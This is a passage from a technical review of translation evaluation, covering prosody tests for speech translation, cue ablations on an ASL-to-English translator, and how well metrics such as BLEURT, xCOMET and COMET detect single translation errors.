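| SeamlessM4T | direct | 61.8% / 13.1% | 38.5% / 13.1% | 0.975 |
| SALMONN | direct | 61.5% / 7.2% | 42.9% / 14.8% | 0.933 |
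| SeamlessM4T | cascade | 60.3% / 11.2% | 30.5% / 8.9% | 0.979 |
| Whisper and NLLB | cascade | 61.2% / 4.5% | 23.3% / 5.2% | 0.980 |
| HuBERT and NLLB | cascade | 40.5% / 0.5% | 19.0% / 2.5% | 0.956 |

SeamlessM4T, a model from Meta, can translate speech directly or transcribe it and then translate the transcript. SALMONN is a language model with audio input. NLLB is a text translation model, and HuBERT is a speech model used here only for transcription.

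The cascade of Whisper and NLLB had the highest xCOMET score, slightly above direct SeamlessM4T, but its translations reflected the prosody in only 23.3% of examples, compared with 38.5% for SeamlessM4T. The scores and the percentages both come from applying xCOMET to the same outputs. Writing *deutsche Lehrer* where *Deutschlehrer* is right probably lowers the ordinary xCOMET score very little. The error becomes visible only when the software compares each output with both translations.

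In the lenient condition, scored by probability, the same cascade is almost level with direct SeamlessM4T, at 61.2% against 61.8%. The cascade's transcripts carry some prosody, mainly as punctuation. A rising voice can produce a question mark, which leads the text model to translate the sentence as a question. The gap is wider in the strict condition, where the cascade scores 4.5% and the direct system 13.1%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random preferences, so even the direct system usually prefers the same translation for both recordings.

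The HuBERT cascade did worst, probably because HuBERT's transcripts have no punctuation. It scored 40.5%, below the 50% baseline, likely because the two recordings often led to identical transcripts and a tie counts as a failure.

The two versions of SeamlessM4T offer the fairest comparison of the two designs because they share their training data and architecture. The direct version did better on all four prosody scores, by 8 points on the lenient free-generation score and 1.5 points on the lenient probability score. Tsiamas and colleagues also compared 31 system variants on the strict free-generation score, adjusting for model size and family. Direct systems beat cascades in all three languages, although their advantage over cascades with punctuation was not quite statistically significant for Japanese. Larger models were not clearly better.

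The SeamlessM4T cascade also beat the Whisper cascade, even though it made more transcription errors (11% of words against 4%). Tsiamas and colleagues suggest that SeamlessM4T transcribes more freely and sometimes picks a synonym that suits the speaker's tone. The errors themselves could also explain the advantage. A transcriber that makes more errors will more often produce different transcripts for the two recordings, and some of the resulting differences in translation will go in the right direction by chance.

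Intonation was the only category that systems solved consistently, and cascades could solve it too. Part of that success comes from the researchers having kept only recordings in which Whisper itself recognised the question or statement. Sentence stress was the hardest category.

### Newer speech models

Many recent systems combine the two designs. A language model with speech input first writes a transcript and then a translation, and the audio remains available while it translates. In theory, it can use the transcript for the words and the audio for the prosody. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, trained such a model and compared it with the same model used as a cascade, without the audio in the second step. On ContraProST's German and Spanish examples, the strict free-generation score was 16.6% with the audio and 15.3% without it. (They counted ties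 as half a success, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2024.)

They also replaced part of the transcript with unrelated words, for example changing "The crust is about 70 km thick" to "The sun shines about 70 km thick". The translations got worse almost as quickly with the audio as without it, so the model was relying on the transcript even when the audio contradicted it. When Romero-Díaz and colleagues put such errors into a quarter of the training transcripts, the model became much better at recovering from them. Its ContraProST score rose to 17.7%, against 15.4% for the same model as a cascade, which is still a small effect.

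In *PLaST*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a second speech encoder designed to recognise emotion. Their system has about two billion parameters, similar to SeamlessM4T. Scored by probability, it averaged 65.0% on the lenient condition and 14.1% on the strict one. The system they started from averaged 60.0% and 9.9%, and SeamlessM4T averaged 61.8% and 13.1%. In a separate experiment, removing the second encoder lowered the lenient score for Spanish from 62.9% to 54.3%, while BLEU for translation from Spanish into English fell only from 41.8 to 41.4. They report no free-generation scores for ContraProST, so it is unclear whether the system writes the right translation more often.

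Speech encoders seem to retain prosody, which suggests that the difficulty lies elsewhere. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 encoders on recorded words such as "subject", which is stressed on different syllables as a noun and as a verb. Each encoder had to represent a recording as more similar to another speaker's recording of the word with the same stress than to one with the other stress. With each encoder's best layer, the highest error rate was 26%, compared with 29% for native listeners. However, stress within a word can also change the vowels, so it may be easier to detect than stress within a sentence.

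Züfle and colleagues trained probes on encoders' representations of ContraProST recordings. Probes using Whisper's representations could distinguish questions from statements and identify the speaker's emotion. SONAR is an encoder trained to give sentences with the same meaning the same vector, and probes using its representations did little better than always choosing the most common answer. These encoders were part of systems that rate translations, and even the systems built on Whisper did not use the prosody in their ratings. Züfle and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains very few examples where prosody matters.

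*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) gives some idea of how larger commercial models compare. It tests whether models can tell which of two meanings a speaker intended, using recordings of an actor stressing different words in English sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 77.5% of the time, the audio version of GPT-4o 68.8%, and people 92.6%. Most of the smaller open models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. These models are now more than a year old, and the task is to choose a meaning, not to translate.

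A cascade in the same study scored 83.4%, higher than either commercial model. It transcribed the speech and marked the stressed words, then translated the transcript with the text version of GPT-4o. A cascade can therefore handle stress well if the transcript records it, and ordinary cascades do poorly on ContraProST because of what their transcripts leave out.

### Synthetic voices and forced differences

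Tsiamas and colleagues list three kinds of noise in their data, the most important being that the synthetic voice does not always express the intended prosody clearly. Yosha and colleagues used OpenAI's speech service in the same way, with asterisks around the stressed words, and report that it often stressed the wrong word or none. Their automatic check confirmed the stress in only about 4,500 of 17,000 recordings. The error rate in ContraProST should be lower because Tsiamas and colleagues chose the best of six voices and discarded unclear cases, although they used software rather than listeners to judge the recordings. They had no suitable classifier for politeness, so they reused the emotion classifier with weights that GPT-4 had suggested.

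Results on synthetic speech may also carry over poorly to real speech, particularly for English stress. Sun and colleagues ran their test on both and checked whether the same encoder layers did well each time. The typical correlation was 0.93 for Japanese pitch accent and Mandarin tone. For English stress, it was 0.50 with Google's synthetic voices and 0.85 with another system's.

The second kind of noise is in the translations, some of which explain too much or do not express the prosody. The third comes from examples whose two meanings are very similar. Tsiamas and colleagues do not expect any of this to change their findings. That seems reasonable for comparisons between systems, because they are all tested on the same faulty examples. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because no people took the test and so it is not known how a good human translator would score.

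A good translator might deliberately use the same translation for both versions of a sentence, which ContraProST counts as a failure because its two translations always differ. For example, *Die Operation verlief wie erwartet* ("The surgery went as expected") suits both a relieved speaker and a sad one, and many translators would write it for both. ContraProST's filtering suggests that such cases are common. Of 718 stress sentences with usable recordings, only 277 remained in the German set, mostly because GPT-4o had produced the same translation for both versions, although its instructions encouraged different ones. For sentences like the one about German teachers, 42 of 147 remained.

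This problem affects the free-generation scores most, since a system has to write two different sentences to pass. A system that translates naturally may score low on free generation and still pass the lenient probability condition, which requires only that the right translation become relatively more probable. The test also presents each sentence in isolation. In a real conversation, earlier sentences would often show whether the teachers teach German or come from Germany, so a system could translate correctly without using the stress.

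## ASL Minimal Translation Pairs: which signals a sign language translator uses

In sign languages, the hands form the signs, while the signer's face, head and upper body add signals that linguists call non-manual. These signals are the counterpart of stress and intonation in speech. American Sign Language (ASL) has its own grammar, separate from that of English, and some non-manual signals are part of it.

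English speakers can turn "Sarah is having a party this weekend" into a question by raising their voice at the end or by changing the word order. Benitez-Quiroz, Gökgöz and colleagues (2014) explain in *Discriminant Features and Temporal Structure of Nonmanuals in American Sign Language* that ASL signers keep the signs in the same order and add a non-manual marker. This marker is mainly raised eyebrows. *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent’s Affective and Linguistic Expressions* gives the example YOU LIKE FISH (linguists write signs as English words in capitals). The signs mean "Do you like fish?" if the signer's eyebrows are raised throughout, but would be a statement if the eyebrows were neutral.

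Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues annotated the faces and heads of 15 Deaf native signers in 2,347 videos. Raised eyebrows were typical of yes/no questions (92.3%) and conditional sentences (89.1%), while lowered eyebrows were typical of questions with a word like "who" or "when" (89.5%). The sign IF is optional in a conditional sentence, and so is a sign for "not" if the signer marks the negation non-manually, usually by shaking the head. Eyebrow movements can be small. Weast (2008), in *Questions In American Sign Language*, measured eyebrows in 270 signed sentences and found that they rose by at most 21% in emotionally neutral yes/no questions.

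A translation system that used only the hands would therefore miss many questions and some conditions and negations. Karabüklü and colleagues built ASL Minimal Translation Pairs (ASL-MTP) to find out which of these signals a system uses.

### Nine phenomena in 1,275 videos

The videos come from the American Sign Language Linguistic Research Project collection (Neidle, Opoku and Metaxas, 2022). They generally include a close-up of the face, and linguists have annotated both the signs and the non-manual signals. Karabüklü and colleagues took the English translation of each video as the matched sentence and edited it to make the mismatched one. For example, they found negated sentences by searching the translations for "not" and "n't", then removed the negation.

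| Phenomenon | Matched | Mismatched | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The movie starts at 7 | The movie starts at 8 | 119 |
| Fingerspelling | Ann hates fish but likes chicken | Beth hates fish but likes chicken | 170 |
| Question words | When did father arrive home? | How did father arrive home? | 123 |
| Negated sentences | Bob hasn't sent the letter. | Bob has sent the letter. | 104 |
| Positive sentences | Bob read a book. | Bob didn't read a book. | 104 |
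| Conditions | If I see my friend, I will be thrilled. | When I see my friend, I will be thrilled. | 205 |
| Yes/no questions | Are Jen and Joe married? | Jen and Joe are married. | 150 |
| Statements | All the men left together. | Did all the men leave together? | 150 |

In fingerspelling, the signer spells a name or word with one handshape per letter. The ninth phenomenon, with 150 videos, is classifiers, which are handshapes that stand for a type of person or thing. Their meaning depends on what the signer has already mentioned. In one video, the classifier refers to a group of friends and cannot refer to a single person.

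Karabüklü and colleagues also separated out the videos in which only non-manual signals mark the condition or the yes/no question. These videos cover 50 conditions and 93 questions. The hands also mark the other 155 conditions and 57 questions.

### What the model receives

The model had to provide token probabilities, and it had to process the parts of the body separately so that the researchers could hide one and leave the others. They also wanted to retrain it, so its training data had to be public. The only available system that met these conditions combines SHuBERT, a network that turns video into vectors, with ByT5, a text model that writes English byte by byte.

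Gueuwou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained the first part, SHuBERT, on about 984 hours of ASL video, mostly from YouTube. For each frame, the software cuts out images of the left hand, the right hand and the face, and records the positions of the nose, shoulders, elbows and wrists. During training, it hides random stretches of these four inputs, each about a fifth of a second long, and the network learns to predict the hidden parts from all the input that remains. Gueuwou and colleagues then trained SHuBERT and ByT5 together on videos with English translations.

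The system was among the best trained on public data, with BLEU scores of 16.2, 23.2 and 4.7 on three test sets. But Gueuwou and colleagues call its absolute performance "still quite poor" and write that neither their model nor others can replace human interpreters for translation on general topics.

Raised eyebrows are the primary signal of a yes/no question, and leaning the head forward is one of the secondary signals. The system receives both in a weakened form. To protect the signers' privacy, the software greys out the face except for the areas around the mouth and eyes, and then blurs the whole face image. The seven body points have only two coordinates each, so moving the head towards the camera barely changes them.

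### Eight ways of hiding part of the signer

A cue ablation hides part of the input. If the model's accuracy on a phenomenon stays the same, the model probably was not using that part for it. Karabüklü and colleagues located the parts of the body automatically and covered them with grey in every frame. They hid:

- the eyes and eyebrows
- the mouth
- the whole face
- the hands
- the hands and mouth
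- the hands and face
- the hands and body, which leaves only the face
- the face and body, which leaves only the hands

Hiding the hands removes their shape and orientation from the input. The wrist positions still show roughly where the hands are, unless the body is hidden too. The table gives pair accuracy for five of the conditions.

| Phenomenon | All cues | Mouth hidden | Face hidden | Hands hidden | Hands and face hidden |
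|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87% | 78% | 77% | 61% | 55% |
| Fingerspelling | 78% | 70% | 72% | 49% | 43% |
| Classifiers | 63% | 59% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| Question words | 75% | 76% | 76% | 66% | 67% |
| Negated sentences | 80% | 77% | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| Positive sentences | 65% | 62% | 66% | 34% | 28% |
| Conditions, hands also mark them | 70% | 66% | 70% | 56% | 54% |
| Conditions, non-manual only | 68% | 68% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
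| Statements | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Yes/no questions, hands also mark them | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Yes/no questions, non-manual only | 9% | 9% | 9% | 15% | 9% |

With all cues visible, the model did best on statements and numbers. It was above chance in every category except yes/no questions, where it almost always scored the statement higher than the question.

Hiding the hands lowered accuracy on numbers by 26 points and on fingerspelling by 29, which left fingerspelling at chance. These drops are expected because the hands carry nearly all the information in both. Accuracy on question words fell only to 66%. The model may have recognised some of the questions without the hands, but the English sentences alone could also explain this score. The matched sentence is a question somebody actually asked, and the mismatched one replaces its question word with another, so the matched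 one may often sound more natural. None of the eight ablations hides the entire signer, so they do not show how well the model would do from the English sentences alone.

Hiding the face also made a difference, but mostly where ASL grammar does not require facial signals. Accuracy on numbers fell by ten points, and hiding only the mouth had almost the same effect. Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that the cause is mouthing, in which a signer silently forms an English word while signing it. This is plausible, but they could not check it because the annotations do not record mouthing. In *The Importance of Facial Features in Vision-based Sign Language Recognition*, Pham and Avramidis (2025) compared the eyes, the mouth and the full face as aids to recognising single signs, and found that the mouth was the most useful non-manual feature.

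Hiding the face barely changed the model's accuracy on sentences where the face does mark grammar. Among items with only non-manual marking, accuracy stayed at 9% on the 93 yes/no questions and went from 68% to 70% on the 50 conditions. Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on the hands and often misses non-manual signals essential to the meaning.

### Why the eyebrows make no difference

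Ordinary video contains the information needed to recognise non-manual markers. *Recognition of Nonmanual Markers in American Sign Language (ASL)* (Metaxas, Liu and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that tracks eyebrow height, eye opening and head position. Given a stretch of video with one of five non-manual markers, it recognised 87.5% of the yes/no questions and 90% of the "if" and "when" clauses. The test was small, with fewer than 20 yes/no questions. *Computer-based Tracking, Analysis, and Visualization of Linguistically Significant Nonmanual Events* (Neidle, Liu and colleagues) reports that a later version found and correctly identified about 90% of the markers in 85 videos, including all five yes/no questions.

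Unlike SHuBERT, these systems measured the eyebrows on a sharp image and learned from videos in which linguists had labelled the markers. The translation model receives a blurred image of the face and must learn what raised eyebrows mean from English translations alone. Karabüklü and colleagues' results cannot show whether the blur removes the signal or the model fails to learn its meaning. A probe trained to detect yes/no questions from SHuBERT's vectors could help distinguish between these explanations.

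The model scored only 4% on the 57 questions that are also marked with the hands, although it depends on the hands for most other things. This suggests another problem, since even a signal on the hands did not make it prefer the question.

Pair accuracy could also miss an effect of the eyebrows if they made the question less surprising, but still more surprising than the statement. The average surprisal difference can detect such an effect, but by this measure too, the model prefers statements in every condition, which Karabüklü and colleagues call a declarative bias.

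### Retraining the model without the face

Accuracy may drop after an ablation because the model lost information it needed, or because the grey patches caused errors in a model that was never trained on signers without hands or a face. The random masking in SHuBERT's training does not prepare the model for this, since it hides each part for only a few frames at a time. Gueuwou and colleagues also tried hiding one part for a whole video, but they chose random masking because it worked better.

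To separate the two causes, Karabüklü and colleagues trained two new versions of the system from scratch, one with the face hidden and one with everything but the hands hidden. They tested each version with the same parts hidden as in training. The table compares these versions with the original model, which had the same parts hidden only during testing.

| Phenomenon | All cues | Face hidden in test | Trained without face | Only hands in test | Trained on only hands |
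|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87% | 77% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| Fingerspelling | 78% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 64% |
| Question words | 75% | 76% | 54% | 72% | 63% |
| Positive sentences | 65% | 66% | 62% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions, hands also mark them | 70% | 70% | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Conditions, non-manual only | 68% | 70% | 72% | 76% | 46% |
| Yes/no questions, non-manual only | 9% | 9% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

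Retraining made almost no difference on numbers. The model loses useful information when the face is hidden, and confusion alone cannot explain the drop. The model also still preferred statements after retraining. Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between training and test does not explain their results.

That holds for numbers, but less well elsewhere. On positive sentences, hiding everything except the hands lowered accuracy from 65% to 53%, while the version trained on only the hands scored 62%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar input. On question words, the version trained on only the hands scored 63%, while the version trained without the face scored 54% despite receiving more information. Some of this difference must come from chance or from the training.

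The researchers did not retrain the model without hand input, so they did not test whether unfamiliar input partly explains their main finding, that the model depends on the hands. This matters little for numbers and fingerspelling, because a model without handshape information has little else to use. For negation and conditionals, the unfamiliar input could account for part of the drop in performance.

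### Statements and questions: 97% and 7%

The model's best and worst scores come from the same contrast, between statements and yes/no questions. When the signer makes a statement, the matched sentence is a statement and the mismatched one is a question, and the roles are reversed when the signer asks a question. Karabüklü and colleagues report the two directions separately, but their published figures can be combined with a simple calculation.

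Suppose a model ignores the video and prefers the statement in a share $q$ of all pairs. It will be right in a share $q$ of the pairs where the signer makes a statement, and in a share $1-q$ of the pairs where the signer asks a question. The average is

$$\frac{q+(1-q)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The source-blind preference raises one score as much as it lowers the other, however strong it is, so an average above 50% is evidence that the video influenced the choice.

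The two groups of yes/no questions scored 4% and 9%, or about 7% together. Averaging that with the 97% for statements gives 52%. The model preferred the statement in 97% of the pairs when the signer made a statement and in 93% when the signer asked a question. With 150 videos in each direction, a difference of four points could easily be chance.

The 97% score is therefore not evidence that the model recognises statements. In the ablations, the score stayed between 95% and 97% whatever the researchers hid, whereas a model that recognised statements from the video should have done worse without the hands and face.

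Sentence length cannot be the whole reason for the preference for statements. "Are Jen and Joe married?" and "Jen and Joe are married." have the same number of bytes, so length gives neither an advantage in total or average surprisal. The most likely cause is that statements are more common than questions in ByT5's training text. The older language models tested on BLiMP showed a similar preference in its question-statement pairs with "ever".

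### Negation with the hands hidden

The same calculation changes the picture for negation, the other contrast that ASL-MTP tests in both directions.

| Visible to the model | Negated sentences | Positive sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Everything except the face | 77% | 66% | 71.5% |
| Only the hands, in test | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| Only the hands, in training and test | 76% | 62% | 69% |
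| Everything except the hands | 69% | 34% | 51.5% |
| Only the body points | 68% | 28% | 48% |

With everything visible, the model averages 72.5% on negation, so it gets information about negation from the video. This is much higher than the 52% for statements and questions, although the 97% on statements alone is higher than either score for negation.

Without the hands, accuracy is still 69% on negated sentences, a drop that Karabüklü and colleagues do not list as significant, but it falls to 34% on positive sentences. The model therefore ranks the negated sentence higher about equally often whether the signer negates the sentence (69% of pairs) or not (66%). The average accuracy of 51.5% gives no sign that the model uses the signer's headshake.

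The headshake could still matter in videos where it is the only marker of negation. Karabüklü and colleagues selected the negated sentences by their English wording. They did not separate out those in which the hands mark the negation, although they did this for questions and conditions. A group of videos in which only the headshake marks negation would be the most direct test.

The averages are estimates, because the two directions use different videos and different English sentences. The model's general preference cancels out completely only if it is equally strong in both sets. Removing the negation from "Bob hasn't sent the letter" deletes just three bytes. To negate "Bob read a book", the researchers had to add "didn't", which could make the sentence more or less natural than the first edit did. ContraProST avoids this problem by testing the same two translations with two recordings.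 A similar test for ASL would need two videos with the same signs, one with a headshake and one without.

Sentence length also affects the scores. Total surprisal tends to favour the shorter, positive sentence, but surprisal per byte can favour the negated one, because the last two bytes of "n't" are easy to predict after the first. This could explain why the model without hands favours negated sentences, even though the translation systems tested on LingEval97 were worse at detecting dropped negations than added ones.

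If length gives the negated sentence the same advantage in both directions, that advantage cancels out in the average, as do the other source-blind preferences. It would not cancel out if the added words were longer or more predictable in one direction. Such a difference could move the average by a few points, and so could chance, since each direction has only 104 videos, but neither is likely to account for the drop from 72.5% to 51.5%.

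### "If" and "when"

In the pairs that contrast "if" with "when", the signer always expresses a condition, so "if" is always right. No pairs test the reverse case, which would give a second score to average with the first, so a model that prefers "if" regardless of what is signed would still succeed.

This matters most for the 50 videos in which the hands do not mark the condition. Their results in all nine conditions are:

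| Hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 68% |
| Mouth | 68% |
| Face | 70% |
| Face and body | 76% |
| Hands | 60% |
| Hands and mouth | 62% |
| Hands and face | 60% |
| Hands and body | 64% |

Accuracy never falls below 60%. It is highest when the model's input shows only the hands, although signers in these videos mark conditionals with the face, head and body. If the model had used raised eyebrows to recognise conditionals, hiding the eyebrows should have lowered its accuracy. A preference for "if" regardless of the video would explain the results better, as would sentences whose content makes "if" more natural than "when".

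With only 50 videos, each one changes accuracy by two percentage points. The difference between 68% and 60% is four videos, and the difference between the highest and lowest scores is eight. An accuracy of 68% is compatible with a true value from about 54% to 79%. Karabüklü and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample could be why they found no effect. Their paper contradicts itself, however, by listing these videos among the cases where hiding the hands significantly lowered accuracy and then giving them as an example where it did not. The second statement is more consistent with a drop of four correct answers.

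For the 155 conditions that the hands also mark, accuracy fell from 70% to between 51% and 59% when the hands were hidden, so the model may use the sign IF when the signer makes it. But a version retrained without the face scored 89% on these videos, 19 points above the original model. Removing the face cannot have helped it detect whether the signer was expressing a condition. More likely, this version happened to learn a stronger general preference for "if". The version trained on only the hands scored 61% on these videos and 46% on the other 50, and may have learned a weaker preference.

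Length could contribute as well, because "when" is two bytes longer than "if", but which word benefits depends on the scoring rule.

It is also uncertain how clearly ASL separates "if" from "when" without a sign on the hands. Both kinds of clause normally have raised eyebrows, and Metaxas and colleagues put them in a single category, as did Neidle and colleagues. Karabüklü and colleagues list a head thrust and a forward body movement as secondary signals of a condition, which might distinguish "if" from "when". Where a signer leaves these out, "When I see my friend, I will be thrilled" could be an acceptable translation of the video, and a model that preferred it would not have made a mistake.

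A set of videos in which "when" is right and "if" is wrong would show how much of the 68% comes from a general preference. Fluent signers could also watch the videos without seeing the translations and choose between the two words. If they could not choose reliably either, the pairs would be a poor test of the model.

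## What BLEURT shows about the same translator, and how well metrics detect single errors

Karabüklü and colleagues based their findings about the sign language translator on surprisal. In a second experiment, they checked whether BLEURT would have led to the same ones. They had the system translate each ASL-MTP video into English, both with the whole signer visible and with each of the eight ablations, and used BLEURT to compare each result with the human translation. The table shows some of the BLEURT averages next to the pair accuracies.

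| Phenomenon | Pair accuracy, all cues | Pair accuracy, hands hidden | BLEURT, all cues | BLEURT, face hidden | BLEURT, hands hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87% | 61% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Fingerspelling | 78% | 49% | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Question words | 75% | 66% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Negated sentences | 80% | 69% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Conditions, non-manual only | 68% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
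| Statements | 97% | 96% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Yes/no questions, hands also mark them | 4% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Yes/no questions, non-manual only | 9% | 15% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

With all cues visible, BLEURT ranges only from 0.41 to 0.54 across the eleven groups of videos. Negated sentences score 0.51 and yes/no questions without a sign on the hands score 0.52, although the model chose the right sentence in 80% of the pairs for negation and 9% of the pairs for those questions. The two groups of yes/no questions have similarly low pair accuracies, yet their BLEURT scores differ by 0.11, almost the full range. The scores therefore seem to depend mostly on how well the model translates the parts of the sentence that the pairs don't test.

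Hiding the hands lowers BLEURT in every group, by 0.14 to 0.32. The largest drop is on the yes/no questions marked only by the face and body, because the hands still show what those questions are about. Hiding the face changes the score by 0.04 at most. On the same yes/no questions it lowers the score by 0.03, which could mean that the model stopped recognising a few questions or that it lost a few mouthed words. Accuracy on the pair test stayed at 9%, which counts against the first explanation.

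BLEURT also detects a decline that the pair test misses. When the hands are hidden, the translations become much worse and BLEURT falls from 0.51 to 0.27, yet pair accuracy on statements is 96%. That accuracy alone might suggest that the model doesn't need to see the hands.

Karabüklü's team also calculated the correlation between BLEURT and pair accuracy for each phenomenon. It ranges from −0.17 for yes/no questions to 0.36 for numbers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They don't say what they correlated, but it was probably the results for single videos. Across the nine averages for numbers, one for each condition, the correlation would be about 0.96, because hiding the hands lowers both scores. BLEURT and the pair test therefore give similar results for which conditions make numbers harder, but BLEURT is a poor guide to whether the model prefers the right number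 in a particular video.

### Why do you have to move out of San Diego?

In one video, the signer asks "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?" The system translated this as "Why do you think this is ASL?" and got a BLEURT score of 0.244. The low score is deserved because only the question word and a few function words are right. But it does not show that "why" is correct, since an equally inaccurate translation beginning with "where" would probably have scored about as low.

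A pair test on the question word has the opposite weakness. It would compare the reference with a copy such as "When do you have to move out of San Diego?" Both sentences mention San Diego because the human translator put it there. The model passes if it assigns a lower surprisal to the version with "why", but this doesn't show that it would write about ASL when generating its own translation.

The output also does not prove that the model recognised the sign for "why". "Why do you think" is a common way to begin an English question, so the text model could have produced it with little help from the video.

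### Two differences between the measurements

Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that minimal pairs reveal specific behaviour that translation metrics do not. Their results support this for their translator, but the two measures differ in two ways. Pair accuracy measures one distinction in sentences given to the model, while BLEURT measures the overall similarity of the model's own output to reference translations. Either difference could explain a disagreement between the results.

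| | Sentences given to the scorer | Translations the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one distinction | pair accuracy | missing |
| Score for overall similarity | missing | BLEURT |

A cleaner comparison would fill in the other two cells. The upper-right cell requires checking the system's own translations for the tested distinction. Software could count how many yes/no questions were translated as questions and how many translations have the right number, but a person would have to judge most of the negations. BLEURT could help if the software compared each output with both the matched and the mismatched sentence, as ContraProST does with xCOMET.

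This check matters for the paper's conclusions because the researchers describe the model as biased towards generating statements, but they measured only which of two sentences it ranked higher. In the pronoun tests, a system that ranked the right word first often wrote a different one.

For the lower left, BLEURT would score both sentences of each pair. In ASL-MTP the matched sentence is the human reference itself, so BLEURT would be comparing that sentence with an identical copy and would almost certainly score it higher than the other sentence. Using a second human translation of each video as the reference would solve this problem.

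The experiment also covers only one metric and one translator, and that translator's output is poor. If most of a translation is wrong, a missing question form accounts for little of its distance from the reference. In a strong system's translation, the same mistake might be the only difference from the reference, and the score would probably reflect it better. So the experiment does not show that BLEURT gives a question and a statement the same score when everything else is equal.

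### DEMETR: the same translation with and without an error

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests text translation metrics directly on such pairs, using 31,000 examples with 35 kinds of change, nearly all of them errors. The researchers used Google Translate to translate sentences of 15 to 25 words from ten languages into English, then corrected serious mistakes by hand. They made one change to a copy of each translation, such as changing the year a Chinese consulate opened from 1979 to 1997. A separate human translation serves as the reference.

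A metric passes if it scores the unaltered translation higher than the altered copy, and a tie counts as a failure. Karpinska and colleagues tested 14 metrics and grouped the errors by severity. Repeating a word is a minor error, translating "church" as "building" is a major one, and changing a name or a number is critical.

| Metric | Critical | Major | Minor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 83.4% | 72.5% | 78.7% |
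| BERTScore | 98.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| COMET | 96.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Prism | 98.7% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| COMET-QE (no reference) | 84.5% | 76.7% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

BLEURT-20, a multilingual version of BLEURT, averaged 95.6% on major errors, which include turning a statement into a question. It therefore usually detects this change when nothing else differs, which suggests that its uniform scores for the sign language translator come from the other errors in the output.

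One item helps explain BLEU's many failures. The reference ends in "how they are written" and the machine translation in "as they are spelled". Replacing "spelled" with "sung" would change the meaning but not the BLEU score, because neither word matches the reference. The most accurate metric, Prism, is itself based on surprisal. It uses a translation model to compute how probable the output is as a paraphrase of the reference.

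Choosing the better of two sentences is only part of what a metric has to do, since a serious error should also cost more than a trivial one. Metrics use different scales, so Karpinska's team divided the drop caused by each error by the drop caused by an empty translation:

$$z=\frac{\text{score}(r,t)-\text{score}(r,t')}{\text{score}(r,t)-\text{score}(r,\text{empty})}$$

Here $r$ is the reference, $t$ the translation and $t'$ its altered copy. A value of 1 means that the error lowers the score as much as leaving the translation blank. Depending on the learned metric, the value is between 0.0038 and 0.07 for a wrong number and between 0.032 and 0.12 for an added word that changes the meaning. For repeating the last word four times, a minor error, it is between 0.086 and 0.72. For BERTScore, the value is 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for writing the sentence in lower case.

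These small differences largely disappear in an average over a test set. Suppose a wrong number lowers a sentence's score by 0.07 of the full drop, the top of the range, and one system gets the number wrong in one more sentence out of 50 than another. Its average falls by 0.0014 of the full drop, as much as if it had left one sentence in about 700 blank. A metric can therefore be almost perfect on minimal pairs and still give a corpus-level score that can't be used to tell how well a system translates numbers.

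COMET-QE, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, was much less reliable. It was near chance at telling the correct translation from a completely unrelated sentence, and in 88% of the pairs it scored a translation higher without its final punctuation. It also did poorly at detecting wrong numbers, "he" changed to "she", and statements turned into questions. The version tested was an early one, and newer metrics of the same type are better.

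### ACES: errors in sentences that resemble the reference

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) made the task harder with a test set of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of error, nearly all of them errors of meaning. In many examples, the good translation is worded differently from the reference, while the wrong one is a near copy. For instance, if the reference has "100 feet", the good translation has "30.5 metres" and the wrong one "100 metres". A metric that rewards shared words will tend to score the wrong translation higher.

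*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 47 metrics that entered WMT's 2022 and 2023 competitions, using a form of Kendall's tau that counts ties as wrong. The table shows the 2023 figures converted to accuracy.

| Error | BLEU | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | xCOMET ensemble | GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
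| Something added | 87% | 72% | 65% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Something omitted | 71% | 91% | 91% | 96% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistranslation | 39% | 71% | 70% | 81% | 83% | 58% |
| Word too specific | 8% | 60% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 73% |
| Word too general | 7% | 51% | 63% | 80% | 81% | 64% |
| Contradicts world knowledge | 12% | 69% | 69% | 79% | 85% | 63% |
| Text left untranslated | 68% | 87% | 86% | 45% | 69% | 55% |
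| Wrong language | 83% | 77% | 54% | 35% | 29% | 43% |

CometKiwi belongs to the COMET family but uses no reference. GEMBA-MQM prompts a GPT model to find and grade errors. COMET-22 did better in the 2022 run than in the other, scoring 77% instead of 63% on words that are too general. BLEURT's results hardly changed, so the two runs may have used different versions of COMET-22.

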